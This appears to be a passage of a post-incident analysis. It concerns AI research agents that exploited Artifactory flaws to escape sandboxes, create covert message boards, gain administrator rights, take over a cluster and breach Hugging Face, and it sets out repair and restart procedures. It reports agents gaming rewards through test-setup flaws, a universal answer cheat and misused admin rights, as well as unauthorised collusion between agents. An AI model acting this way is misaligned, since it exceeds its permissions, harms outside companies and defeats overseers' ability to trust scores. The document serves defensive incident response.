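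### Five flaws in 48 days

The dates when agents first used each flaw in Artifactory give a rough measure of how long a repair was likely to last.

| First use | Kind of flaw | What agents gained | JFrog's identifier and first public fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Request forgery | Indirect internet access | OpenAI has not matched it to an identifier |
| 26 June | Faulty check when renewing a token | Administrator rights | CVE-2026-65616, fixed 15 July |
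| 8 July | Another way to make the service send requests | Internet access after the rebuild | OpenAI has not matched it to an identifier |
| 9 July | Writing outside the intended part of the image cache | A false image under a trusted name | CVE-2026-66384, fixed 12 August |
| 13 July | Unsafe handling of package data | Running code on the server, then its signing key | CVE-2026-65617, fixed 27 July |

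The Linux kernel flaw of 19 July is not in the table because it was not in Artifactory and was already public.

After the first flaw, four more followed in 48 days, or one every 12 days on average. If new flaws turn up at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none for t days is

e^(−t/12).

A team that patched every known flaw and changed nothing else would have had about an 8% chance (e^(−2.5)) of going 30 days without an incident.

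The 8% depends on several assumptions, some clearly wrong. The calculation treats the five flaws as separate. OpenAI calls the flaw behind the July escape separate and previously unknown, but doesn't explain how it relates to the request forgery of 26 May. If the two were the same weakness reached in two ways, there were three new flaws in 48 days, and the chance of a quiet month rises to about 15%.

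The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four events. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from one flaw every 5 days to one every 44, so the chance of a month with no new flaws could be anywhere from 0.2% to 51%. The calculation supports the conclusion that another flaw is likely soon much better than it supports any particular percentage.

The rate was not constant either, with gaps of 31, 12, 1 and 4 days between first uses. At the average of one flaw every 12 days, the repaired service would have had only a 15% chance of failing within 47 hours, but it did. The search effort was growing. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July, and the agents that found the new board could share what they learned. Three of the five first uses fall between 8 and 13 July. At that pace, a month without a new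 flaw would have been practically impossible.

Other factors would lower the rate. Agents probably find the easiest flaws first, and each flaw that JFrog fixes leaves one fewer to find. The rate also depends on how much computing goes into the search. JFrog puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models). If that figure covers all five flaws, agents used about 600,000 GPU-hours for each. If the effort per flaw stays the same, a laboratory with a hundredth of OpenAI's computing might go three years between flaws instead of 12 days. Later models will probably need less computing per flaw.

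The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. If a team's own agents attack the rebuilt service as hard as the original agents did, and flaws turn up at an average of one every 12 days, a two-day test has about a 15% chance of finding the next flaw. The team would need to test for 28 days to have a 90% chance. A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the service is safe, but it is still worth running because it can catch a repair that failed outright.

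### How fast JFrog could repair its product

JFrog learned of the token flaw from OpenAI on 6 July and released a public fix nine days later. It released a fix for the package-handling flaw 14 days after agents first used that flaw, and a fix for the image-cache flaw 34 days after agents first used it. JFrog rated the token and package-handling flaws high severity and the image-cache flaw medium, even though the image-cache flaw had let agents store their own image under a trusted name. Each rating covers a single flaw, but agents combine flaws, and JFrog's notice for the July releases warned that several of them together could amount to a critical attack on a server that allows anonymous access. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against it in production.

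These dates are hard to reconcile with JFrog's statement that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog may have given OpenAI a private fix, or it may have counted routes that OpenAI blocked itself as patched. Either way, "fully patched" can only have meant patched against the flaws known at the time, and agents used at least two others that week.

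JFrog is right that speed matters, and a fix that arrives in nine days is far better than one that arrives in ninety. But the three flaws with identifiers took 19, 34 and 14 days from first use to public fix, an average of about 22. If agents kept finding a new flaw every 12 days and each took 22 days to fix, they would have nearly two working flaws available at any moment.

OpenAI's own blocks came sooner than the public fixes, on average about 9 days after a flaw's first use, but that still leaves agents with a working flaw more than half the time. To cut that to a tenth of the time, the team would have to notice and block each flaw within about 30 hours of its first use. OpenAI didn't notice the 9 July flaw until after the 19 July alert, so faster fixes from JFrog could not have helped during those ten days.

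Artifactory also had many more flaws to find. JFrog's advisory page lists one Artifactory advisory for the nearly two years between August 2024 and late July 2026. Then, from 27 July to 28 August, JFrog published 43: one critical, 17 high, 23 medium and two low. JFrog had already removed some of these flaws from its newer versions. Judging by the version numbers, though, 35 of the 43 affected the version released on 26 May, the day agents first got out through the service.

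Six of the 43 flaws allow request forgery, each in a different part of the product. This isn't surprising, because a package proxy fetches things from addresses, and each type of package has its own code for doing so, which can get the address check wrong. Fixing one flaw leaves the others, whereas a firewall around the proxy would limit all six.

JFrog disclosed the critical flaw last, on 28 August, saying that in the default configuration someone with network access but no credentials might become an administrator. Customers who had installed every fix up to 25 August still had the flaw. The September warning from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was about this flaw, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September. On 26 October JFrog released fixes for several more high-severity problems, and it is withholding the details until customers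 have had time to upgrade.

Artifactory went from one advisory to 43 mostly because people and models had started looking hard for vulnerabilities, so nobody can tell from the count whether it is unusually insecure.

### The response from 20 July

OpenAI's second response dealt with all three conditions. Responders deleted the agents' accounts and pods, reinstalled the hosts known to be compromised, and blocked both the package-handling flaw and the agents' route to control of the cluster. They also started to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI changed the design by removing Artifactory from the research container service.

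Hugging Face's response, as its 16 July disclosure describes it, resembles OpenAI's second one in two of three respects. Hugging Face closed the two ways a malicious dataset could run code on its servers, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials widely. It also tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will start. But it could not remove the component that agents had attacked, because processing datasets from strangers is a large part of what it does, whereas OpenAI used Artifactory for convenience and could do without it.

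| | OpenAI, 5 to 7 July | OpenAI, from 20 July | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Blocked the token routes and limited requests | Blocked the package-handling flaw and the route to control of the cluster | Closed both ways of running code through a dataset |
| The state | Rebuilt Artifactory and revoked the agents' credentials | Reinstalled hosts; began rebuilding the cluster, database and storage | Rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials widely |
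| The design | Removed the shared credential from new workloads but kept the connected proxy | Removed Artifactory from the service, denied outbound traffic and required microVMs | Tightened the rules for starting programs; still processes outside datasets |
| Next recorded entry by the agents | 8 July | None published | None published |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI also stopped the ExploitGym runs and, by 25 July, all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. With the agents no longer running, the record would show no return even if OpenAI had made only the July repair.

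Hugging Face's repair was tested slightly better. The agents' last recorded action in its systems was on 13 July, and OpenAI's evaluations ran for another six days. During that time, agents still had copies of Hugging Face credentials, and some agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. No account describes them getting back into Hugging Face, but many of the agents that led the attack had finished their runs by 12 July, so it's unclear how many were still trying.

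OpenAI said it had reinstalled "known compromised" hosts and removed "known footholds", which leaves open whether there were others. In August it reported that it had started a full rebuild, but gave no date for finishing. The main reason to rebuild the cluster is to remove footholds that nobody had found, and the rebuild should do that only once it is complete. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the repairs, so there is no outside check on OpenAI's account.

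### Earlier cases where a patch was not enough

Device makers and government agencies have previously told customers to do more than patch. In May 2023 Barracuda found intruders exploiting a zero-day in its Email Security Gateway, a device that filters email. It sent patches to all the devices within days, but in early June it told customers to replace every affected device, whatever patch it had. The intruders had been using the flaw since October 2022, so they had had seven months to install their own software. The security firm Mandiant found that they responded to the patch by changing that software and adding new ways to keep their access. In August the FBI warned that it considered all affected devices compromised, even patched ones.

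In early 2024, intruders exploited flaws in Ivanti gateways, which connect staff to company networks, before fixes were available. On 31 January CISA ordered US federal agencies to disconnect the gateways within about two days. Before reconnecting one, an agency had to reset it to factory settings and install a fixed version. It also had to replace the passwords, keys and certificates the device had held. About a month later, CISA and agencies in several other countries warned that CISA had kept administrator access to a gateway through a factory reset in a laboratory test. Ivanti replied that it knew of no case where this had happened on a customer's device after the recommended steps were taken.

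A factory reset runs on the compromised machine, using software that the intruder may have changed. A rebuild should therefore start from outside the machine, with a disk image that was never stored on it and a deployment system it could not write to.

Cloudflare took the most extensive measures on the least evidence of compromise. After the intrusion that it traced to four missed credentials, it reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to reach equipment in a Brazilian data centre that was not yet in use. Cloudflare sent that equipment back to its manufacturers, who found no sign of compromise, and replaced it anyway.

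These cases are mainly about what intruders leave behind on a system. All three involved intruders who were trying to stay, and two involved closed devices that the customer couldn't easily inspect. A container running a package service is much easier to recreate than an email filter, so a team will rarely need new hardware. The cases also don't help much in deciding whether to change the design, since a customer who replaced a Barracuda device with a newer one still had an email filter facing the internet. They are famous because patching failed, while the many patches that worked are rarely written up.

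### The case for patching alone

Most flaws need only a patch. A team that rebuilt its package service for each of JFrog's 43 advisories would have done so more than once a day for a month, leaving very little time for research. Nearly all software has undiscovered flaws, so their existence alone isn't a reason to replace it. The decision changes when there is evidence that somebody has exploited a flaw.

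A replacement component has flaws too, and fewer people may have looked for them. A rival package proxy with no published advisories may still have unpublished flaws, as Artifactory did before July, and Artifactory has now had more scrutiny than most of its competitors. Staff also make mistakes with systems they don't know. These are good reasons not to change vendors in a hurry, but they apply less to changing the design, because removing the proxy's internet connection adds hardly any new code.

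Some controls also held. Agents failed to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May and in the three attempts on 6 July. OpenAI's firewall refused the direct connection on 9 July, and the block on token routes seems to have lasted until the service was gone. Each fix did its job, which is a fair argument for patching, but agents that fail at one route can try another with very little effort, and they do.

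As a rough estimate, suppose that patching each newly exploited flaw stops the affected research for 2 days, and that replacing the package service with an offline alternative stops it for 14. At 2.5 new flaws a month, patching would stop the research for 2 days at the start and 5 more each month.

| Time since the first repair | Days lost by patching | Days lost by replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 | 14 |
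| 2 months | 12 | 14 |
| 3 months | 17 | 14 |
| 6 months | 32 | 14 |

Counting only lost research, patching is the better choice for a little over two months, which may be why it tempts people deciding during an outage, who are usually thinking about the next week. The table leaves out the harm to other companies, which in July was far greater than a few days' delay. The figures also depend on the team noticing every flaw as soon as agents use it, and on the replacement working. The new service would need occasional repairs too.

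A team can combine the two approaches by patching the service and reopening it within a day or two for ordinary coding tasks, while keeping agents that are good at finding flaws off it until the new design is ready. This would have delayed OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations but caused little other disruption.

### From evidence to action

A team should follow every row of the table that matches its evidence, because the actions add up.

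| Evidence found | Action required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker reports a flaw, and complete logs show that nobody used it | Patch it, and block the affected function until then | Most of JFrog's 43 advisories, for most customers |
| Agents tried to get through a service, and every attempt failed | Stop the run, patch whatever they tried, and search for other attempts with the same aim | Artifactory on 8 May |
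| Agents used a flaw with an ordinary user's rights | Block the flaw, rebuild the service from clean sources and cancel the credentials it issued | Artifactory on 26 May |
| Agents became administrators of a service or ran code on it | Do all of that, replace every key the service held, and restore no data from after the earliest sign of them | Artifactory on 26 June and 13 July |
| Agents took control of a host or a cluster | Reinstall it from outside, and treat everything that ran on it as compromised | OpenAI's cluster on 19 July |
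| Agents used a service to reach the internet or to communicate | Remove the connection or the shared storage before agents return, even if the flaw is closed | Artifactory from May |
| Agents came back through the same service after a repair | Replace the design, since another patch would leave the same opening | Artifactory on 8 July |
| Nobody can inspect a device, or show that a reset cleans it | Replace the device | Barracuda's email filters |
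| Logs are missing, or agents could have changed them | Assume the worst that the agents' access allowed | OpenAI's monitoring after agents read its credentials |

On 5 July, knowing that agents had become administrators of Artifactory, responders took most of the steps in the matching row. OpenAI's on-call staff had also known since 27 June that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. Under this table, that knowledge alone would have been enough reason to keep agents away from a connected Artifactory, whichever flaw the agents had used and however well it was patched.

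## Restoring the model, the tasks and the results

After an ordinary break-in, a team repairs its systems and tries to keep the intruder out. OpenAI's intruder was a model the company had trained on the same infrastructure, and OpenAI planned to keep training and testing similar models there. Rebuilding the servers did not change what the model had learned, the tasks that had led it to the package service, or the scores it had received along the way.

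### What training rewarded

Reinforcement learning can reward behavior that nobody intended. OpenAI searched the reasoning of agents in the training runs behind its internal research model and found several such cases. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and scored highly. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, which had no function for setting it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and also scored well.

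Over part of one of these runs, agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it. When they lacked the tool, some agents improvised a way to communicate.

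The message board returned on 8 July among agents whose model had trained while the old board existed. This is consistent with learned behaviour but doesn't prove it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board didn't know of any other. It thought of asking other agents for help only after it had noticed them using the package service and concluded that its own task was impossible. By then, seven hours had passed since it found that it could create folders in the service. This looks more like invention than memory, though a model can learn to search for such openings without remembering a particular one.

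OpenAI's trend data are limited too, because they cover one run and OpenAI measured them with monitors it had improved by studying the intrusion. It has not published a comparison with a run in which agents could not reach each other. Still, one would expect a rising rate if the rewards were responsible, and a clean-up should assume that they were. The team wastes some retraining if that assumption is wrong, but wrongly assuming the opposite puts the same tendencies back into a repaired environment.

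### Finding every affected model

A training run regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers may start new runs from a checkpoint, train a smaller model to imitate it, or use it to write training data, and any of the resulting models may inherit its behaviour. A team can trace these models using the reach map method, starting from the affected checkpoints and adding every model made from one or trained on its output.

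By 23 July, OpenAI had locked the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model family behind most of the attack. On 25 July it also stopped all training and use of models derived from the main one. But its search had missed the checkpoint that it found still running on 29 July. OpenAI also removed copies of the checkpoints from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys.

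A list of known jobs will miss a forgotten copy. Comparing the weight files in storage, the models answering requests, and each model's training history is safer. The checkpoint of 29 July should have appeared among the models answering requests, since it had some traffic. Encryption helps with copies that nobody finds, because an encrypted copy is useless without its key. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now encrypts the checkpoints of Astra, the large model it released in September.

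Deciding which models count as affected is harder. OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several new research models in May and June, and found rare cases of improvised channels in the training of more than one model. The agents that used the stolen signing key on 19 July ran on a different model, from the same family as Astra. OpenAI has reported locking only the family behind the Hugging Face breach and models derived from that family.

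A stricter rule would cover every model that trained with access to Artifactory between 20 April, the date of the earliest known file, and 20 July, when OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access. This might include most of a laboratory's newest models, and locking all of them may be impractical. The team could at least test each one for the behaviour before using it again.

### Discard, retrain or restrict

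Deleting an affected model removes the risk that somebody steals it or restarts it by mistake. But it also destroys the best evidence of how the behaviour arose, and the model on which researchers could test a fix. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the affected period removes whatever the model learned during that period. This is expensive, and it works only if the tasks and the sandbox have changed. Otherwise, the new model can learn the same behaviour.

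Giving the affected model further training is cheaper. OpenAI did this with the long-running model it had withdrawn from internal use earlier in the year. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them and added a monitor that follows the whole session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved.

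The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems generous, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. The replay also tested the safeguards more than the model, since a safeguard can catch an action that the model is still inclined to take.

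Restricting the model behind most of the July attack was a fairly easy choice, because OpenAI had never meant to release it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product, and OpenAI kept it available with the safeguards that had been missing from the evaluations.

For a research model, it is probably best to keep one encrypted copy for study, with the key held outside the research team, and to train any successor from an earlier checkpoint. Further training alone seems acceptable only for a model that will always run with monitoring and strong isolation.

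### Contaminated episodes and generated data

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, with its score. Removing a bad episode from the stored data protects the next model, but it does nothing for a model that has already learned from it. A team should remove

- episodes in which an agent reached the internet, another agent or a service's controls without permission;
- episodes whose answers may have come from a message board, even if the agent did nothing else wrong;
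- text, code and scores that an affected model produced for training other models.

Training data that an agent generated for other models is easy to overlook. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the internal model had generated any, because the question was outside their agreed scope, and OpenAI has not answered it publicly. OpenAI does say that it is improving its filters for machine-written training data and will run alignment tests on models used to teach others, even if it never releases them.

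Records from the network and the package service are a better basis for filtering out bad episodes than the agents' reasoning, because they don't depend on what the agent wrote. Searching the reasoning for signs of cheating misses episodes where an agent cheated without writing about it, and a model trained on the remaining episodes could learn to cheat silently. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning.

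The filter can be crude because the team has plenty of clean episodes. Suppose 5,000 of a million stored episodes are contaminated. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly removes 2% of the clean ones would leave 500 contaminated episodes and discard 19,900 clean ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly removes 10% would leave only 50 contaminated episodes and still keep about 895,000 clean ones.

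### Tasks that nobody can solve

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, though these made up only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Even if agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they could have discussed only about 15 of the other 700. Agents may have discussed unsolved tasks more partly because they work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board.

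An unsolved task may be impossible or just very hard. The agent that started the main board concluded that it could not extract the secret through the intended flaw, because the program discarded everything the flaw produced. Wijk and colleagues report ExploitGym's estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had earlier solved some of these tasks by another route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted because it checked only the answer.

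Ordinary training tasks caused the same trouble. The spreadsheet task of 8 May depended on links that the agent couldn't open, and the task of 12 May needed a missing protein file. When the intended method fails, an agent that has learned to persist tries whatever else it can reach, and in a sealed sandbox it can reach little besides the package service. Agents in ExploitGym had another reason to try the package service, since they often looked for a different version of the program they were attacking. If a workaround produces a good score, the next version of the model is more likely to try it.

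OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task is solvable in the intended way. The check described earlier for packages, running each reference solution in a sandbox identical to the agent's, would find many of these faults. Three more checks would help:

- Open every link and file that the instructions mention, from inside the sandbox. This would have caught the tasks of 8 and 12 May.
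- Go through the conditions that the scorer checks and confirm that the agent's permitted tools can meet each one. This would have caught the social media task.
- Repeat a sample of these checks during the run, and withdraw any task whose reference solution stops working.

Many exploitation tasks have no reference solution. A team can sort these into solvable, impossible and unknown, and remove the impossible ones. The unknown ones are worth keeping for evaluations, because a later model may show a new ability by solving a task that no current model can. They don't belong in training, and in an evaluation they need the strictest isolation and a time limit for the agent.

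Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But if every claim that a task is broken earned a reward, agents would learn to call hard tasks broken. The team should mix deliberately broken tasks with solvable ones and reward the claim only on the tasks it broke.

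OpenAI has a simple test of this kind, in which a task needs a search tool that isn't available. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to mention that the tool was missing.

### Scores that no longer count

Within an hour of the main message board's start, one agent posted what it believed was a way to work out the answer to any ExploitGym task without attacking the target. Another agent later checked the method against a real answer and found that it worked. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this universal cheat took under four hours to develop. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting on the board.

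Any agent that submitted such an answer would have got full marks, so a high score from these runs is no evidence of skill.

Low scores are unreliable too. Some agents tried to crash their own target programs as an experiment for the group, which risked ruining their attempts. Others with identical tasks worked together on genuine solutions, so even a score obtained without cheating may not show what one agent could do alone. A team therefore can't recover a valid score by removing the known cheats. It should void every score from a run whose agents could reach the board or a compromised service, including the May and June runs, and mark the old numbers as invalid wherever they appear.

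The rerun needs fresh sandboxes and new answers that nobody can calculate from public material. The scorer should also check that the agent used the intended method. Lower scores on the rerun aren't a reason to relax a model's safeguards, because the agents' earlier break-ins to two companies' systems are still evidence of what they could do.

### What the production prompt changed

In preliminary runs of the test OpenAI built after the incident, the production system prompt and harness could make attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundred times rarer than with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models. Its technical report identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another, and does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the rest of the harness.

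The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect with Astra in simulated hacking exercises, according to the system card. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took the forbidden kind of action in 60 of 499 attempts. When they explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra sometimes noticed that the exercises were simulated, so the rates in real systems could differ.

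Adding a clear rule takes little effort, and both results suggest that research runs should have one unless there is a strong reason to leave it out. But a rule can't replace isolation. In a test based on the incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of attempts without production safeguards. If a prompt reduced that rate a hundredfold, to 0.48%, 96 agents in a run of 20,000 would still go out of bounds, and in July a single agent started the main message board.

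Astra's rate in the same test was 0%, which is a real improvement. But if 500 attempts produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 120 agents in 20,000. Astra also often reasoned about whether the task was impossible on purpose, so it may have behaved differently because it suspected a test.

A second test exposed agents to a simulated message board containing improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of attempts. Astra never followed them, but it interacted with the board in 27% of attempts. OpenAI warns that a clean result doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

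### Returning in stages

OpenAI's second restart was much more cautious than the one of 7 July. On 20 July it shut down the container service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one, giving priority to safety and alignment research. It kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically restore even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations.

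Until 6 August, OpenAI used most of its reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models to test the new protections. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that one large training run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller ones were still paused.

When OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, computing for Astra-class training fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of it to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. A pause on one model therefore disrupts research less than it seems to. The restrictions also have to apply to the environment as well as the model, because the other models may run under looser rules.

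A team can make its restart depend on a checklist, with a named person responsible for each line.

| Before the restart | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is repaired | Probes fail wherever they should, and a capable model has tried to break out | Head of security |
| Affected models are locked | Storage, traffic and training records agree | Owner of the model store |
| Training data is clean | The filter finds contaminated episodes that someone planted | Training lead |
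| Tasks are solvable | Reference solutions work in the sealed sandbox | Evaluation lead |
| Old scores are void | Every report that used them carries a correction | Evaluation lead |
| The model stays within bounds | Decoy and message-board tests, with and without the production prompt | Alignment lead |
| The stop works | A drill has halted a test run and everything it started | On-call lead |

The person who gives final approval should not need the run's results and should first read what the agents did last time. On 7 July, nobody responsible for the repair understood the message board.

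The first stage uses only probes and reference solutions, with no agents. The second runs a few hundred agents on ordinary tasks, and the third is a full-sized run of ordinary tasks. The last stage runs the cybersecurity evaluations on separate infrastructure. Small stages limit the damage but can easily miss rare behaviour. If one agent in 5,000 would start a message board, a trial with 200 agents has a 4% chance of including one. The trial agents should also have the same time and reasoning budget as agents in the full run, because long-running agents caused most of the trouble in July.

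At any stage, the run should stop again if

- a sandbox reaches an address that it shouldn't, or a probe succeeds;
- agents exchange information through a service that isn't meant for it;
- an unapproved administrator account appears, or someone uses a decoy credential;
- scores rise suddenly on tasks that no model had solved before;
- a locked model answers a request.

Most of these signs come from the environment's own records because a restart that relies on reading the agents' reasoning will probably become less safe with each new model. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does.

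OpenAI is setting thresholds for three responses to misbehaviour during training: immediate containment, a correction while the run continues, or a correction before the next run. The five signs above all call for immediate containment. If an agent searches its own sandbox for an answer file, the team could correct the behaviour during the run, provided that they withhold the reward. If the same sign appears again after a restart, the team should return to the checklist and find out which approval was wrong before trying another fix.
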